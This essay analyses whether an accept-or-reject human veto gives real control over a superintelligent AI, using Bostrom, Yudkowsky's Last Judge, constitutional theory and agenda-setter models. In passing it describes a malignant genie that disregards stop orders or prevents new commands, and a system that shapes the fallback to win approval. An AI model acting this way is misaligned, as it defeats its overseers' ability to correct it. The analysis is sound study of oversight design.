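# Whether a bare accept-or-reject veto gives humans control over a superintelligence

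## Genies, sovereigns and the proposal that humans accept or reject

A superintelligence is an artificial system that surpasses human beings in general intelligence, including the ability to plan. One of the simplest safeguards researchers have proposed for keeping such a system under human control is a veto. The system works out a plan on its own, and people look at the plan or a forecast of its results, then accept or reject the plan without editing it. The proposals discussed here mostly concern a machine that would settle the long-term future of humanity. They give people a deliberately weak veto, partly so that those who hold it cannot use it to take charge of that future themselves.

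Much of the vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), which sorts possible systems into four "castes". An oracle answers questions. A tool is software that does a job without pursuing goals of its own. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives (p. 148). A genie told to eradicate malaria would do so and then stop. A sovereign with a mandate to improve human health would start with malaria only if it judged that the best place to start, and its work might never end.

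The term "sovereign" includes AIs that don't rule anything. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, counts an AI that holds an office job and never takes over the world as a sovereign, and says a human would be one too if he or she were artificial. The notes compare the castes by goal-directedness, the extent to which a system acts on a set of preferences, and oversight, the degree to which humans have an ongoing say in what the system does. A veto adds some oversight to sovereigns, which by default have very little.

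### How far apart the two castes are

Bostrom argues on page 149 that the difference between a genie and a sovereign is shallower than it looks, even though these definitions make a genie seem like a servant and a sovereign like a master.

A sufficiently powerful genie that took commands literally might kill its user and everyone else the first time it was used, because a large command can be literally fulfilled in disastrous ways. A genie worth building would therefore have to understand the intention behind a command and interpret it charitably. Bostrom compares such a genie to a super-butler. But a machine that understands its owner this well can probably also predict the owner's next command, so it is hard to see what anyone gains by making it wait for that command.

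A sovereign could have the final goal of obeying the spirit of the commands people would have given if they had built a genie instead. It would then do whatever a genie would have done, and it could ask when it could not guess a command.

The argument depends heavily on how well the system predicts commands. An outside observer could not tell a sovereign that guesses every command correctly from a genie. The two differ when the sovereign guesses wrongly, because it has already acted, while a genie would have waited for a command. Bostrom's premise that a superintelligence would guess well is reasonable, but it makes the resemblance a matter of degree.

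Many people would still prefer a genie because its owner could order it to stop. Bostrom calls this advantage largely illusory. A stop command works when the genie has made an innocent mistake, but not in the malignant case, where carrying out the existing command has become its final goal and it disregards the new order. In a note on page 285, Bostrom adds that making the genie incapable of disobeying would not be enough either, because it could act to prevent anyone from issuing a new command.

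A veto first appears in his discussion as a possible extra for genies. Before acting on a command, the genie could forecast the main results, show the forecast to the user and ask for confirmation. Bostrom names this a genie-with-a-preview, and he observes at once that if engineers could build the function into a genie, they could build it into a sovereign as well. So the request for confirmation does not mark off one caste from the other. (Whether a sovereign that has to ask permission has thereby turned into a genie is a separate question, and a harder one.)

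The castes do differ in the safety precautions they allow (p. 150). Engineers can keep an oracle in a box, cut off from the world except for its answers. A genie is harder to box, but its designers might still try what Bostrom calls domesticity, a motivation that severely limits the scope of the system's ambitions. Neither method works for a sovereign. A sovereign's advantage is that its designers could build it so that no person or group has any special influence over the outcome, whereas a genie or an oracle gives enormous power to whoever controls it. Designers who want that impartiality but fear they have made a mistake need a check that relies on neither boxing nor domesticity, and human approval before launch is one candidate.

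### The Last Judge and ratification

Two proposals attach this kind of check to a sovereign, and both intend the sovereign to have the same goal. Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers, suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that the machine should do what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and should act only where those idealised wishes agree. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone, so idealised, might want not to end up as paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The machine should then prevent the paperclips and not interfere with the toppings. The entry also warns that this goal is far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at such a machine.

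Yudkowsky's essay is ten years older than Bostrom's book and does not use the word "sovereign", but the machine it describes fits the definition. Yudkowsky worried that the procedure for working out humanity's wishes might run exactly as designed and still harm people. As a safeguard, the programmers could look at the predicted outcome before setting the machine irrevocably in motion. Or they could appoint what he called a Last Judge, somebody chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome and "return one bit of information, 1 or 0". He thought a Last Judge might be necessary, but that setting one up safely would not be trivial and that settling the question would require a more developed theory of safe AI.

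He was firmer about the limits of the role. He wrote that programmers may have an off switch but not a steering wheel. They can abandon their work, vote among themselves on whether to abandon it, or leave that decision to a Last Judge, but they may not adjust a running system until it produces a future they like.

Arbital restricts human feedback further, to a single bit. One human volunteer looks at the output and answers 1 to proceed or 0 to stop, and after a 0 the programmers receive no other information. To enforce this, the entry suggests that the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. Otherwise, a volunteer who rejected the future they had seen could walk out and tell the programmers what was wrong with it.

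Bostrom calls his version ratification, and he introduces it on page 225 as the question of whether humans should review an AI's plans before anyone puts them into effect. With an oracle they do so anyway, since people decide what to do with its answers, but for the other castes the question is open. In his example, the builders of a sovereign that would carry out coherent extrapolated volition keep it switched off and first make an oracle whose only job is to predict what would happen if they ran the sovereign's code. The oracle presents its forecast and gives the operator ways to explore it, which might include pictures of the future, counts of the sentient beings alive at different times, their average, highest and lowest well-being, and intimate biographies of a few randomly chosen individuals. It might also bring up features the operator would not have thought to ask about. If the forecast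 shows a ruined world, the builders scrap the code and try something else.

These tools would give a reviewer much more than a brief, narrow look, and she could form detailed opinions. Bostrom nevertheless proposes on page 227 that she have a simple veto and not fine-tune the outcome. After she had used the veto a few times, the builders would abort the project. An endnote to this proposal, on page 299, refers to Yudkowsky's Last Judge.

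Later writers have proposed different judges. In one scheme described on Arbital, the system first works out the coherent extrapolated volition of everybody on Earth. It then works out the volition of the project's contributors, and this second, idealised group can accept or reject the first result but cannot correct its details. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, examines designs that give the off switch to an idealised version of a single person. It argues that a mistake in defining that idealised person could give the switch to a mind that does not share the concerns of the human it stands for. The simpler case, in which the reviewer is a living person or group, comes first.

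### The bare veto as a protocol

Without the oracles and the explosives, the arrangement has three steps.

1. The system chooses a plan and presents it to the reviewer, directly or through a forecast of its results.
2. The reviewer answers yes or no.
3. After a yes, the system executes the plan as presented. After a no, the plan lapses and the fallback happens instead.

Call the reviewer's power in step 2 a bare veto. It is bare because of everything that the reviewer cannot do:

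- amend the plan, even in a detail that she considers an obvious slip;
- choose among several plans, since she sees one at a time;
- give reasons that the system has to act on;
- propose a plan of her own.

Suppose the plan would end malaria and also put all the world's farmland under the system's management. A reviewer who wants the first but dreads the second can only accept both or reject both. The veto doesn't limit what she can examine, though. Bostrom's operator may spend months studying the biographies and statistics, but at the end can still only accept or reject the plan.

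The accept-or-reject protocol does not specify what happens after a rejection, and the proposals differ on this. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a rejection before the final launch leaves humanity no worse off than before. In Bostrom's, the builders write new code after each rejection until they reach the limit on rejections, when the project ends. In the Arbital scheme, a first rejection leads to a second candidate, which excludes those parts of the extrapolated population that would ignore everyone else's wishes if they held unchecked power. After a second rejection, the machine shuts down safely, and the people involved think again or switch to a course they agreed on beforehand.

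Voters in that scheme must also ignore the possibility that the next candidate, or a fresh start after a shutdown, might be better. The designers want to know only whether the plan is too horrible to allow. An ordinary human reviewer would find it hard to judge a plan this way, because a person deciding whether to refuse something naturally asks what she will get instead.

How often the reviewer can use the veto also matters. A Last Judge decides once whether to approve the launch, and that decision covers the whole future, so the judge has no veto after saying yes. A system could instead submit its plans one at a time for approval, and the reviewer would then keep her veto for as long as the arrangement lasted. Both count as a bare veto because the reviewer can only accept or reject.

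### What silence means

Designers also have to decide whether the system must wait for a yes or may act unless it hears a no when the reviewer gives no answer. Yudkowsky's essay requires a yes, since the Last Judge "has to say 'Yes' first", though his phrase about an off switch might suggest the other rule. Bostrom's genie-with-a-preview likewise asks for confirmation before proceeding. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes something closer to acting unless told no. One danger it lists is that the idealised person could fail to trigger the off switch because of a fault in the implementation, and the AI would then go ahead.

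The two rules give identical results if the reviewer always answers in time. They differ when she is asleep, ill, dead, undecided or still reading. If the system must wait for her answer, it does nothing new in the meantime, so she can block a plan by failing to reply. Under the opposite rule, the plan goes ahead if she doesn't reply, so she has to notice every plan she would want to stop and reach a verdict before the deadline.

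*Superintelligence 15* mentions that requiring consent takes human labour and causes delay. A system that checked in once a day and performed an enormous number of tasks in between would lose little. But if its overseer had to understand every decision about its internal resources, it could become very slow, perhaps too slow to compete with machines that didn't need consent. This creates a standing temptation to switch to the rule under which silence counts as consent. The temptation ought to be weak for a single decision about the entire future of humanity, and in both proposals to use the veto for that decision, the machine waits.

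The report has so far assumed that the system obeys the reviewer's answer. Bostrom's malignant genie would not, and people can break the arrangement too. For example, a team that fears a rival might launch with the veto disabled after too many refusals. Until the report discusses disaster, it sets these cases aside and assumes that a yes produces the plan as presented, a no produces the fallback, and nobody bypasses the reviewer.

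Even if the system is obedient, the reviewer's control is uncertain, because "control" covers both which outcomes she can prevent and which she can bring about.

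## The power to block and the power to direct

A party has negative power over an outcome if it can prevent it whatever anyone else does, and positive power if it can guarantee it. Under the bare-veto protocol, the reviewer has negative power over every plan the system could present, because she can refuse any of them. She has positive power only over the fallback outcome.

Constitutional lawyers have long argued about similarly one-sided powers, mostly those of kings. One dispute is whether someone who can only refuse takes part in the decision at all.

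### Montesquieu's two powers

Discussions of this distinction usually start with Montesquieu's chapter on the constitution of England in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748, Book XI, chapter 6). Montesquieu separates a power to enact (*faculté de statuer*) from a power to prevent (*faculté d'empêcher*). Someone with the power to enact can ordain things on their own authority or amend what others have ordained, while the power to prevent only allows them to annul another body's resolution, as the tribunes could in ancient Rome.

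The power to amend is therefore part of the power to enact. A reviewer who could strike only the farmland clause from the malaria plan would hold a little of the power to enact. Being able to approve the plan, however, adds nothing to the power to refuse it. Montesquieu says that a person who approves merely declares that he will not use his power to reject.

Montesquieu gave a bare veto to people he thought needed protection but should not be in charge. Nobles may reject tax laws but not write them, since on taxes they would be tempted to look after themselves. The king must be able to reject laws, or the legislature would soon strip him of his prerogatives, but liberty would be lost if he could enact laws himself. Montesquieu adds that the king doesn't even need to propose laws, because he can always reject the results of proposals he dislikes. That reasoning works for a king who wants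 to keep what he has, but a king who wants a harbour built can't get it with a veto if the legislature isn't interested.

### Whether refusing counts as taking part

The French jurist Raymond Carré de Malberg argued in *Contribution à la théorie générale de l'État* (1920) that a power to prevent is only a power of resistance, and that whoever holds it in principle takes no part in lawmaking. In his view, only the power to enact laws makes a head of state part of the legislature. Applied to AI, this would mean that a human reviewer with only a veto can obstruct the AI's planning but takes no part in it.

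Glénard (2004), in *La doctrine publiciste française et la faculté d'empêcher*, finds nothing in Montesquieu to support the claim that the holder of a veto takes no part in lawmaking. Montesquieu writes that the executive should have a share in legislation through its power of rejecting. He also has the two chambers of the legislature check each other by the same power, and both chambers take part in lawmaking. According to Glénard, Carré de Malberg drew the idea from the French constitution of 1791 and from German royalist legal theory, then attributed it to Montesquieu. Under the 1791 constitution, the king could only delay a law. If the next two legislatures passed the same decree again, he was deemed to have consented.

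Carré de Malberg had in mind a veto that others could eventually override. He classed an absolute refusal of consent, along with approval, under the power to enact. Glénard calls this playing with words, since an absolute refusal of consent is an absolute veto, and he seems right. But even under Carré de Malberg's own scheme, a reviewer whose refusal is final would count as taking part in enactment.

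Charles Eisenmann answered Carré de Malberg in a 1933 essay, part of which Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas (2025) set as an examination text. He held that legislative power belongs only to those whose consent the constitution requires before a law takes effect. It makes no difference whether the head of state withholds his signature or lodges a formal objection, since in both cases there is no law. An American president is a mixed case, because by vetoing a bill he gives up his own part in that law but also raises the majority that Congress needs from one half to two thirds.

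Eisenmann held that a right to propose or amend laws does not make someone a member of the legislature, provided that the right to propose is not exclusive. A deputy who introduces a bill has little control over the result if every other deputy can introduce a rival one. Under a bare veto, only the system can propose, so even Eisenmann's theory gives no reason to discount that power.

Scholars still disagree about where Montesquieu put the king. Vile (1998), in *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*, reads him as placing the king outside the legislature, with a veto over its work but no positive part in making laws. Troper, a French legal theorist, counts the king as one of three authorities that jointly hold the legislative power, because his veto is absolute. This disagreement matters little for the question of control, because a person can belong to the body that makes the law and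 still have no say in what the law contains. Eisenmann, for example, considers the king a full member of the legislature but says, in a passage Glénard quotes, that the king takes no part in settling the text.

The better argument for the blocker is that a veto gives its holder bargaining power. Troper explains that laws in Montesquieu's England are moderate because bodies with opposed interests must all consent, so only a compromise can pass. But the two chambers can enact and amend laws as well as reject them. A reviewer with a bare veto can't bargain with the system in these ways. She gets a compromise only if the system foresees that she would otherwise refuse and includes one in the plan before she sees it.

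### What each side can force

Game theorists and logicians describe this sort of power in terms of a party's *effectivity*, the sets of outcomes it can force alone. A party can force a set if it has a strategy that keeps the outcome inside the set whatever the others do. When one party moves and the other replies, the second party's strategy is a rule that fixes a reply to every possible first move, as *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) sets out. A reviewer's strategy might be "refuse everything" or "accept any plan that leaves farmland alone".

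A person who can only accept or reject plans can guarantee the fallback, which is the outcome when no plan is accepted, by rejecting everything. She cannot guarantee avoiding it, because the system might present no plan at all. She can therefore guarantee that the outcome falls within a given set if and only if that set includes the fallback.

The system can present a plan *x*, which makes the outcome either *x* or the fallback, or it can present nothing, which guarantees the fallback. It cannot rule the fallback out, because the reviewer may refuse any plan it presents. The system can therefore force the outcome into a set if and only if the set includes the fallback, and the same is true of the reviewer. Neither can bring about a plan alone, but together they can bring about any plan that the system can write.

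The result is even stranger if the designers require the system to present a plan. The system can then no longer force the fallback, because the reviewer might accept. The reviewer can still force it by rejecting the plan, and she can also ensure that some plan goes ahead by accepting whatever the system presents. She can therefore force strictly more than the system can, although the system still writes every plan.

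Effectivity doesn't capture the system's advantage because it compares complete strategies, as though both parties picked them in advance, whereas in the protocol the system chooses first. Suppose the system could write a thousand plans, and the reviewer would accept four hundred of them over the fallback. A system that knows her well can get any of those four hundred, or the fallback if it prefers. She can choose only between the one plan it proposes and the fallback. She could gain the advantage by committing beforehand to accept only the plan she likes best, but the protocol has no step for this. How much the system gains by going first depends on how bad the fallback is for her.

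Effectivity is more useful for saying which facts about the future the reviewer can settle. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, sorts a party's power over a statement into four categories:

- Full Control: the party can make the statement true and can make it false.
- Positive Determination: it can make the statement true but cannot make it false.
- Adverse Determination: it can make the statement false but cannot make it true.
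- Full Inability: it can do neither.

Wang objects to treating every failure to bring something about as the same inability. A voter who can veto a bill but not pass it is in a different position from one who can do neither.

Under a bare veto, only the two middle categories ever apply, so the reviewer never has Full Control of anything and is never in Full Inability. Any statement is either true or false in the fallback, where no plan goes ahead, and she can guarantee that result but never the opposite. If malaria would continue under the fallback, she can prevent its eradication but cannot bring it about. If farmers would keep their land under the fallback, she can guarantee that they keep it.

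The system also has the power to block. Wang, discussing how to contain an AI, warns that a system unable to cause a breach might still be able to guarantee that none occurs, and could use that as leverage. Under a bare veto, the system can guarantee that malaria continues by never presenting a plan to end it.

### Why voting-power indices give each side half

Political scientists have measures of voting power that might be applied here. The two standard ones come from Shapley and Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) and Banzhaf's *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965). Both start from a rule specifying which groups of voters can pass a proposal, and count how often a given voter decides the result.

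The Shapley–Shubik index measures a voter's power as the share of all possible orders of saying yes in which that voter is pivotal, meaning that their yes is the one that makes the measure pass. When a system and a reviewer must both agree, whoever says yes last is pivotal. Each comes last in one of the two possible orders, so each scores 1/2.

Banzhaf's method instead counts the winning groups in which each party is critical, meaning that the group would lose without that party. Here the only winning group contains both parties, and both are critical to it. Each party again gets 1/2 when the scores are scaled to add up to one.

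Neither calculation takes into account who wrote the plan, so the results would be the same if the human drafted every plan and the machine could only accept or reject it. Half the voting power describes how often a party's vote matters once a plan has been proposed, and should not be read as half the control over the future.

The sociologist James Coleman objected to the Shapley–Shubik index in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1971). It treats a vote as a contest over a prize to be divided, he argued, whereas most votes decide whether a group will act. He proposed separate measures of a voter's power to prevent action and power to initiate it. Both count the cases in which a voter is critical:

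- The power to prevent is that number divided by the number of winning groups.
- The power to initiate is the same number divided by the number of losing groups.

The system and the reviewer can form four groups: neither of them, the system alone, the reviewer alone, and both. Only the group with both wins, and the other three lose. The winning group would lose without the reviewer, so her power to prevent is 1/1 = 1. She could make one of the three losing groups win by joining it, so her power to initiate is 1/3. If five reviewers must all agree with the system, only one of the 64 possible groups wins, so each reviewer's power to prevent is still 1, but her power to initiate falls to 1/63.

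| Measure | System and one reviewer | System and five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index | 1/2 each | 1/6 each |
| Banzhaf index, scaled to add up to one | 1/2 each | 1/6 each |
| Coleman's power to prevent | 1 each | 1 each |
| Coleman's power to initiate | 1/3 each | 1/63 each |

Adding reviewers leaves each person's power to block unchanged but almost eliminates anyone's power to get something done. The two older indices show only that each person's share of power shrinks.

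Coleman's measures come much closer to the distinction between negative and positive power, but they still give the system and the reviewer identical scores. To "initiate" in his sense is to supply the missing yes to a plan that already exists. The reviewer's 1/3 comes from the single case in which the system favours the plan and her consent carries it. She did not think of the plan or put it forward, as "initiate" would ordinarily imply, and no count of winning and losing groups could distinguish doing so from approving it.

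### A brake without a steering wheel

Philosophers of action have a good reason to doubt the argument's assumption so far that an unused power does nothing. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is content with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. Frankfurt says the driver is still guiding the car, because the driver is ready to intervene if necessary and can do so more or less effectively.

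A defender of the veto could apply Frankfurt's view to a reviewer who reads a plan, likes it and lets it through. She has changed nothing, but she was ready to stop the plan, so she might be guiding the system as truly as the driver guides the car.

Frankfurt's example doesn't fit a bare veto because his driver has a steering wheel. A driver with only a brake is in roughly the position Yudkowsky described for the programmers. If both drivers like the village at the bottom of the hill, both can get there without touching the controls, and an observer couldn't tell the two journeys apart. But if they wanted to visit a different village across the valley, the driver with the steering wheel could turn off and go there, while the other could only stop on the hillside. The brake lets a driver control whether the car goes on, but not where it goes.

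A car's brake gives more control than most vetoes because the driver can use it at any moment. A driver going down a hill can stop at a viewpoint halfway, so the brake gives the driver positive power to choose any stopping place along the road. A Last Judge has to decide before the AI starts to act, whereas a reviewer who approves plans one at a time can still stop the AI after some of them have been carried out.

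In "Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory" (2000), the political philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes two ways citizens can control a government. They have indirect authorial control when they elect the people who make the laws, and editorial control when they can contest particular decisions that others have drafted. A veto seems editorial, because the reviewer works on a text that somebody else has written.

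An editor can also cut a paragraph, or send the piece back with a note saying that the second half doesn't follow from the first, and expect a revised version. A reviewer with a bare veto can only reject a plan, so she has less influence over what it contains. Pettit's citizens also get a hearing in which their reasons count, while the system need not act on the reviewer's reasons. But the reviewer has more power than a citizen over whether a plan goes ahead, because she can stop it alone. Pettit does not give each citizen a veto, since a government subject to millions of vetoes could hardly act.

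### A test for direction

The two drivers suggest that we can tell blocking from directing by changing only the reviewer's aims and seeing whether the outcome changes.

Any of three people might hold the veto when the system presents its plan to end malaria and take over the world's farmland. Ana wants malaria gone and has no opinion about farmland. Bela also wants malaria gone, but would rather live with the disease than see farmers lose their land. Chidi would have preferred the system to work on clean water, but thinks that ending malaria, even with the farmland takeover, is better than nothing.

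Ana and Chidi accept the malaria plan, and Bela refuses it. Ana and Chidi get the same future even though they want different ones. Chidi would still have got the malaria plan if he had cared most about schools or about settling Mars. His aims affect the result only by determining whether he prefers the plan to the fallback, so a fixed plan can lead to at most two outcomes, however much reviewers differ.

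Bela's case shows that the test needs to be stricter. Her aims change the outcome, but only to the fallback, where malaria continues. She wanted malaria to end and the farms to be left alone. A reviewer directs the system only if her aims move the outcome towards what she favours. Pettit asks for something similar in *On the People's Terms* (2012), where controlling a government requires both influence over it and the use of that influence to impose a direction.

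The test assumes a fixed plan, but a capable system that predicts Bela's refusal might leave the farmland out before she sees the plan. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust what they do to the response they expect, so a power can shape events without anyone using it. Bela's veto then gives her some power to direct the plan, but only as far as the system must change it to get her approval. Chidi still doesn't get clean water, because he would have accepted the malaria plan as it stood.

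The opposite mistake is to credit the veto with direction that comes from the system's own goals. Bostrom's sovereign that aims to do whatever people would have commanded might well give Chidi the clean water he wants, but it would do so even if he had no veto. The fair comparison is therefore between the same system with and without the veto. The veto adds no direction if the system already does exactly what the reviewer wants, but if the system doesn't care what she wants, the veto adds whatever the system has to concede to win her consent.

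## What a take-it-or-leave-it offer leaves to the reviewer

How much the system must concede to win approval depends mainly on what happens if the reviewer rejects its offer. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed why, using American towns and school districts where residents can only approve or reject the budget that officials put on the ballot. If they reject it, the district spends whatever the law prescribes, perhaps last year's amount or nothing. Garrett and McCubbins, in *When Voters Make Laws*, describe this as a Hobson's choice, for example between overcrowded schools and a new bond measure, since voters cannot amend the measure to bring it closer to what they want.

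In a district with only one voter, that voter would hold a bare veto over the school superintendent's budget.

### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal call whoever controls the ballot the agenda setter. Their model assumes the following:

- Voters have single-peaked preferences. Each voter has one favourite budget and likes a budget less the further it lies above or below that favourite.
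- Only the setter can make proposals.
- There is one vote, so a rejected proposal doesn't come back in a revised form.
- Everyone knows the fallback, which the setter cannot change, and the setter knows the voters' preferences.

In the basic version, the setter wants the largest budget that will pass. Romer and Rosenthal also consider a setter that prefers a particular budget. This changes little, because a setter that can pass a larger budget than it wants can also pass the one it prefers.

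When the model is applied to AI, the reviewer's ideal point is *h*, the system's is *a* and the fallback is *q*. Suppose the reviewer judges a plan only by its distance from *h*, so that 20 points too many is as bad for her as 20 points too few. Single-peaked preferences don't guarantee this symmetry, but it simplifies the arithmetic. We can then solve the model by working backwards from her answer.

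She accepts a plan *x* if it is at least as close to her ideal as the fallback is, or |*x* − *h*| ≤ |*q* − *h*|. Her acceptance set is therefore an interval centred on *h*. Its ends are the fallback, *q*, and the fallback's mirror image on the other side of her ideal, 2*h* − *q*. The system proposes *a* if *a* lies inside the interval. Otherwise it proposes the end nearer to *a*.

Imagine a plan that sets the percentage of fields to be turned back into forest in a region where farming is in decline. The reviewer prefers 50 per cent and the system prefers 100. If she rejects the plan, 30 per cent of the fields will revert to forest anyway. She will accept anything from 30 to 70, so the system proposes 70. That is as far from 50 as the fallback is, so she gains nothing by accepting. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. If she needed a small gain to accept, the system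 could propose 69.9.

The other fallbacks work the same way:

| Fallback | Plans she accepts | Outcome | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 to 90 | 90 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 20 |
| 50 | only 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 20 |

With a fallback of 0, the system gets everything it wants. With a fallback of 50, the outcome stays at 50 because the reviewer already has her ideal. With a fallback of 70, it stays at 70 because the system wants more forest than that and she wants less. Without a veto, she would get 100 in every row, and if she could amend the plan, she would always get 50.

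Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get voters to approve. Under standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition, provided a new bridge is worth building at all. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a new one that they all consider too expensive.

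Their example has three voters, and the condition of the old bridge determines whose vote decides. On a panel of reviewers, it would also matter whose vote decides. Suppose three reviewers with ideals of 40, 50 and 60 face a fallback of 30. They would accept plans up to 50, 70 and 90. A system that needs a majority proposes 70, while one that needs all three proposes 50. Requiring unanimity leaves the decision to the reviewer whose ideal is closest to the fallback. If one reviewer's ideal were 30, the fallback would stay in place.

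### Changing the reviewer's aims

The test for direction is whether the outcome changes when only the reviewer's aims do. If the fallback stays at 30 and her ideal moves from 50 to 55, her acceptance set runs from 30 to 80, so the system proposes 80 instead of 70. The outcome moves twice as far as her ideal and ends up 25 points from it, compared with 20 before. Given her new ideal, she would prefer the old plan at 70.

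A reviewer who wants more forest dislikes the fallback more, so she will accept an offer further above her ideal to avoid it. Once her ideal reaches 65, she accepts anything up to 100, and raising her ideal further doesn't change the outcome. Reviewers with ideals of 65, 80 and 95 all get 100. Chidi, who wanted clean water but would accept the malaria plan as it stood, was in the same position.

The system's response helps her if she moves the other way. When her ideal drops from 50 to 45, the system's proposal drops from 70 to 60, which is closer to what she now wants. So the veto gives her some influence over the outcome when the options lie on a line, but only when her aims move towards the fallback and she becomes harder to please. If her ideal drops below 30, she refuses everything the system would want to propose, and the outcome stays at 30.

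### Plans with many features

Real plans differ in more than one respect. *Extreme Agenda Setting Power in Dynamic Bargaining Games* (Duggan and Ma, 2017) describes the one-offer model for any number of dimensions. The setter still picks the plan it likes best from those that enough voters like at least as much as the status quo.

If the reviewer still judges plans by their distance from *h*, the plans she accepts form a ball centred on *h* with the fallback on its surface. When *a* lies outside the ball, the system's best acceptable plan is the point where the straight line from *h* to *a* crosses the surface.

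Bela, for example, wanted to end malaria without any farmers losing their land. Suppose each issue is scored from 0 to 100, and a point on one scale matters as much to her as a point on the other. Her ideal is 100 for malaria eliminated and 0 for farmland taken, while the system would like 100 on both. If she refuses the system's offer, no farmland is taken but only 40 per cent of malaria is eliminated, which is 60 points from her ideal. The system proposes to eliminate all the malaria and take 60 per cent of the farmland. This is also 60 points from her ideal, and she accepts it. The system has given up only the 40 per cent of the farmland it needed to give up to get her consent.

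If plans differ along only one dimension, only one other plan is as bad for Bela as the fallback. In two dimensions there is a circle of such plans, and a plan for the world's future would have an enormous number of dimensions. The system picks whichever of these plans it prefers, so Bela accepts one that falls as far short of what she wants on farmland as the fallback did on malaria.

The proposal can also be written as a weighted average of the two ideal points:

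*x* = (1 − *t*)*h* + *ta*, where *t* = |*q* − *h*| / |*a* − *h*|, with a maximum of 1.

The weight on the system's ideal, *t*, is the reviewer's distance from the fallback divided by her distance from the system's ideal. For Bela, *t* is 0.6. In the forest example with a fallback of 30, *t* is 20/50, or 0.4, which again gives a plan of 70.

The formula shows that a veto can give more useful direction when there are several issues. Suppose a third scale measures how much the malaria campaign relies on bed nets instead of drugs, and everyone, including Bela, is at 50, as is the fallback. If Bela changes her mind and wants 60, the system's proposal moves to about 54, because a small concession on nets helps keep her consent and loses the system little. The farmland taken also rises slightly, from 60 to about 60.5, because the fallback now differs from what she wants on two scales, which makes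 her a little easier to satisfy.

### A floor, and what lies above it

In any number of dimensions, the reviewer's final distance from her ideal, *h*, is the smaller of |*q* − *h*| and |*a* − *h*|, where *q* is the fallback and *a* is the system's own ideal.

An offer therefore can't leave her worse off than the fallback, as long as she understands both options. She does better than the fallback only if the system's ideal is closer to hers than the fallback is. Suppose the system wanted only 60 per cent of the fields to become forest. With a fallback of 30, she would get 60 and be 10 points from her ideal instead of 20. But she would have got 60 without a veto too, so the improvement comes from the aims she and the system share.

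A veto is therefore worth the amount by which the system's ideal is worse for the reviewer than the fallback. If the system's ideal is 100 and the fallback is 30, the veto saves her 30 points. If the fallback is 0, the veto saves her nothing, because the fallback is as bad for her as the system's ideal.

The reviewer can still benefit when there are gaps between the possible plans. If fields could only go back to forest in blocks of 25 per cent, a system facing a fallback of 30 per cent could not propose 70. The only acceptable plan would be 50, and the reviewer would get her ideal by luck. A more capable system can write a greater variety of plans, so it would leave fewer of these gaps.

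### Choosing the fallback

The veto is worth little when the fallback is bad, so improving the fallback can help the reviewer as much as giving her more powers. Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that a large majority of voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without their approval, a result they call seemingly perverse and paradoxical. If the setter can do nothing without approval, rejecting the budget leaves voters with no public services, and they will approve a very high budget to avoid that.

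The same could be true of an AI system. In the forest example with a fallback of 0, the reviewer ends up with 100. If she let the system turn 40 per cent of the fields into forest without asking, the fallback would be 40 and the system could get her to accept no more than 60. Giving up part of her veto would leave her better off, provided the system stopped at 40 after a refusal.

Romer and Rosenthal applied this reasoning to proposals before the US Congress in the 1970s that aimed to eliminate waste by reviewing federal programmes from a budget of zero at least every five years. They suggested that the reviews might instead strengthen agencies whose programmes most legislators would never allow to lapse, because refusing an agency's budget would now end its programme. An AI design in which every refusal switches off services that people already depend on would have the same weakness. It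 looks stricter than a design that keeps the last approved plan running, but refusal does more harm, so the reviewer will accept a worse plan to avoid it.

The outcome also depends on who controls the fallback, which is fixed by law in Romer and Rosenthal's model. A system that could lower the fallback from 30 to 10 before making its proposal would get 90 instead of 70, without misleading anyone or overriding a refusal. A sovereign that stays switched off until the reviewer approves it cannot lower the fallback, but a system that submits its plans one at a time might be able to, because its earlier plans affect what happens when she refuses a later one.

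### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school elections gave Romer and Rosenthal a way to test the model. A school district there needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit, so that limit was its fallback if voters rejected the budget. The limit came from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916, which grew by 6 per cent a year. As a result, the fallback depended on decisions made half a century earlier, and in many districts it was zero. If the setter model is right, districts with a poor fallback should spend more than otherwise similar districts, whereas the fallback wouldn't matter if budgets simply reflected what the middle voter wanted.

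In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) extended the theory to elections with uncertain turnout. Their empirical work followed in the early 1980s. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) report in *If at First You Don't Succeed* that an equation that took the fallback into account explained school spending significantly better than the standard middle-voter equation. They then analysed 111 Oregon districts that held budget elections in 1971, estimating how the proposed budget and the vote depended on the fallback, incomes, tax shares and numbers of pupils.

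They found a threshold at about $211 per student, which they interpreted as the least a district needed to keep its schools open. Districts with a fallback just below the threshold proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than districts just above it. The average proposal across the sample was $957 per student. Some districts that failed to pass a budget did close their schools for several months, although this was rare.

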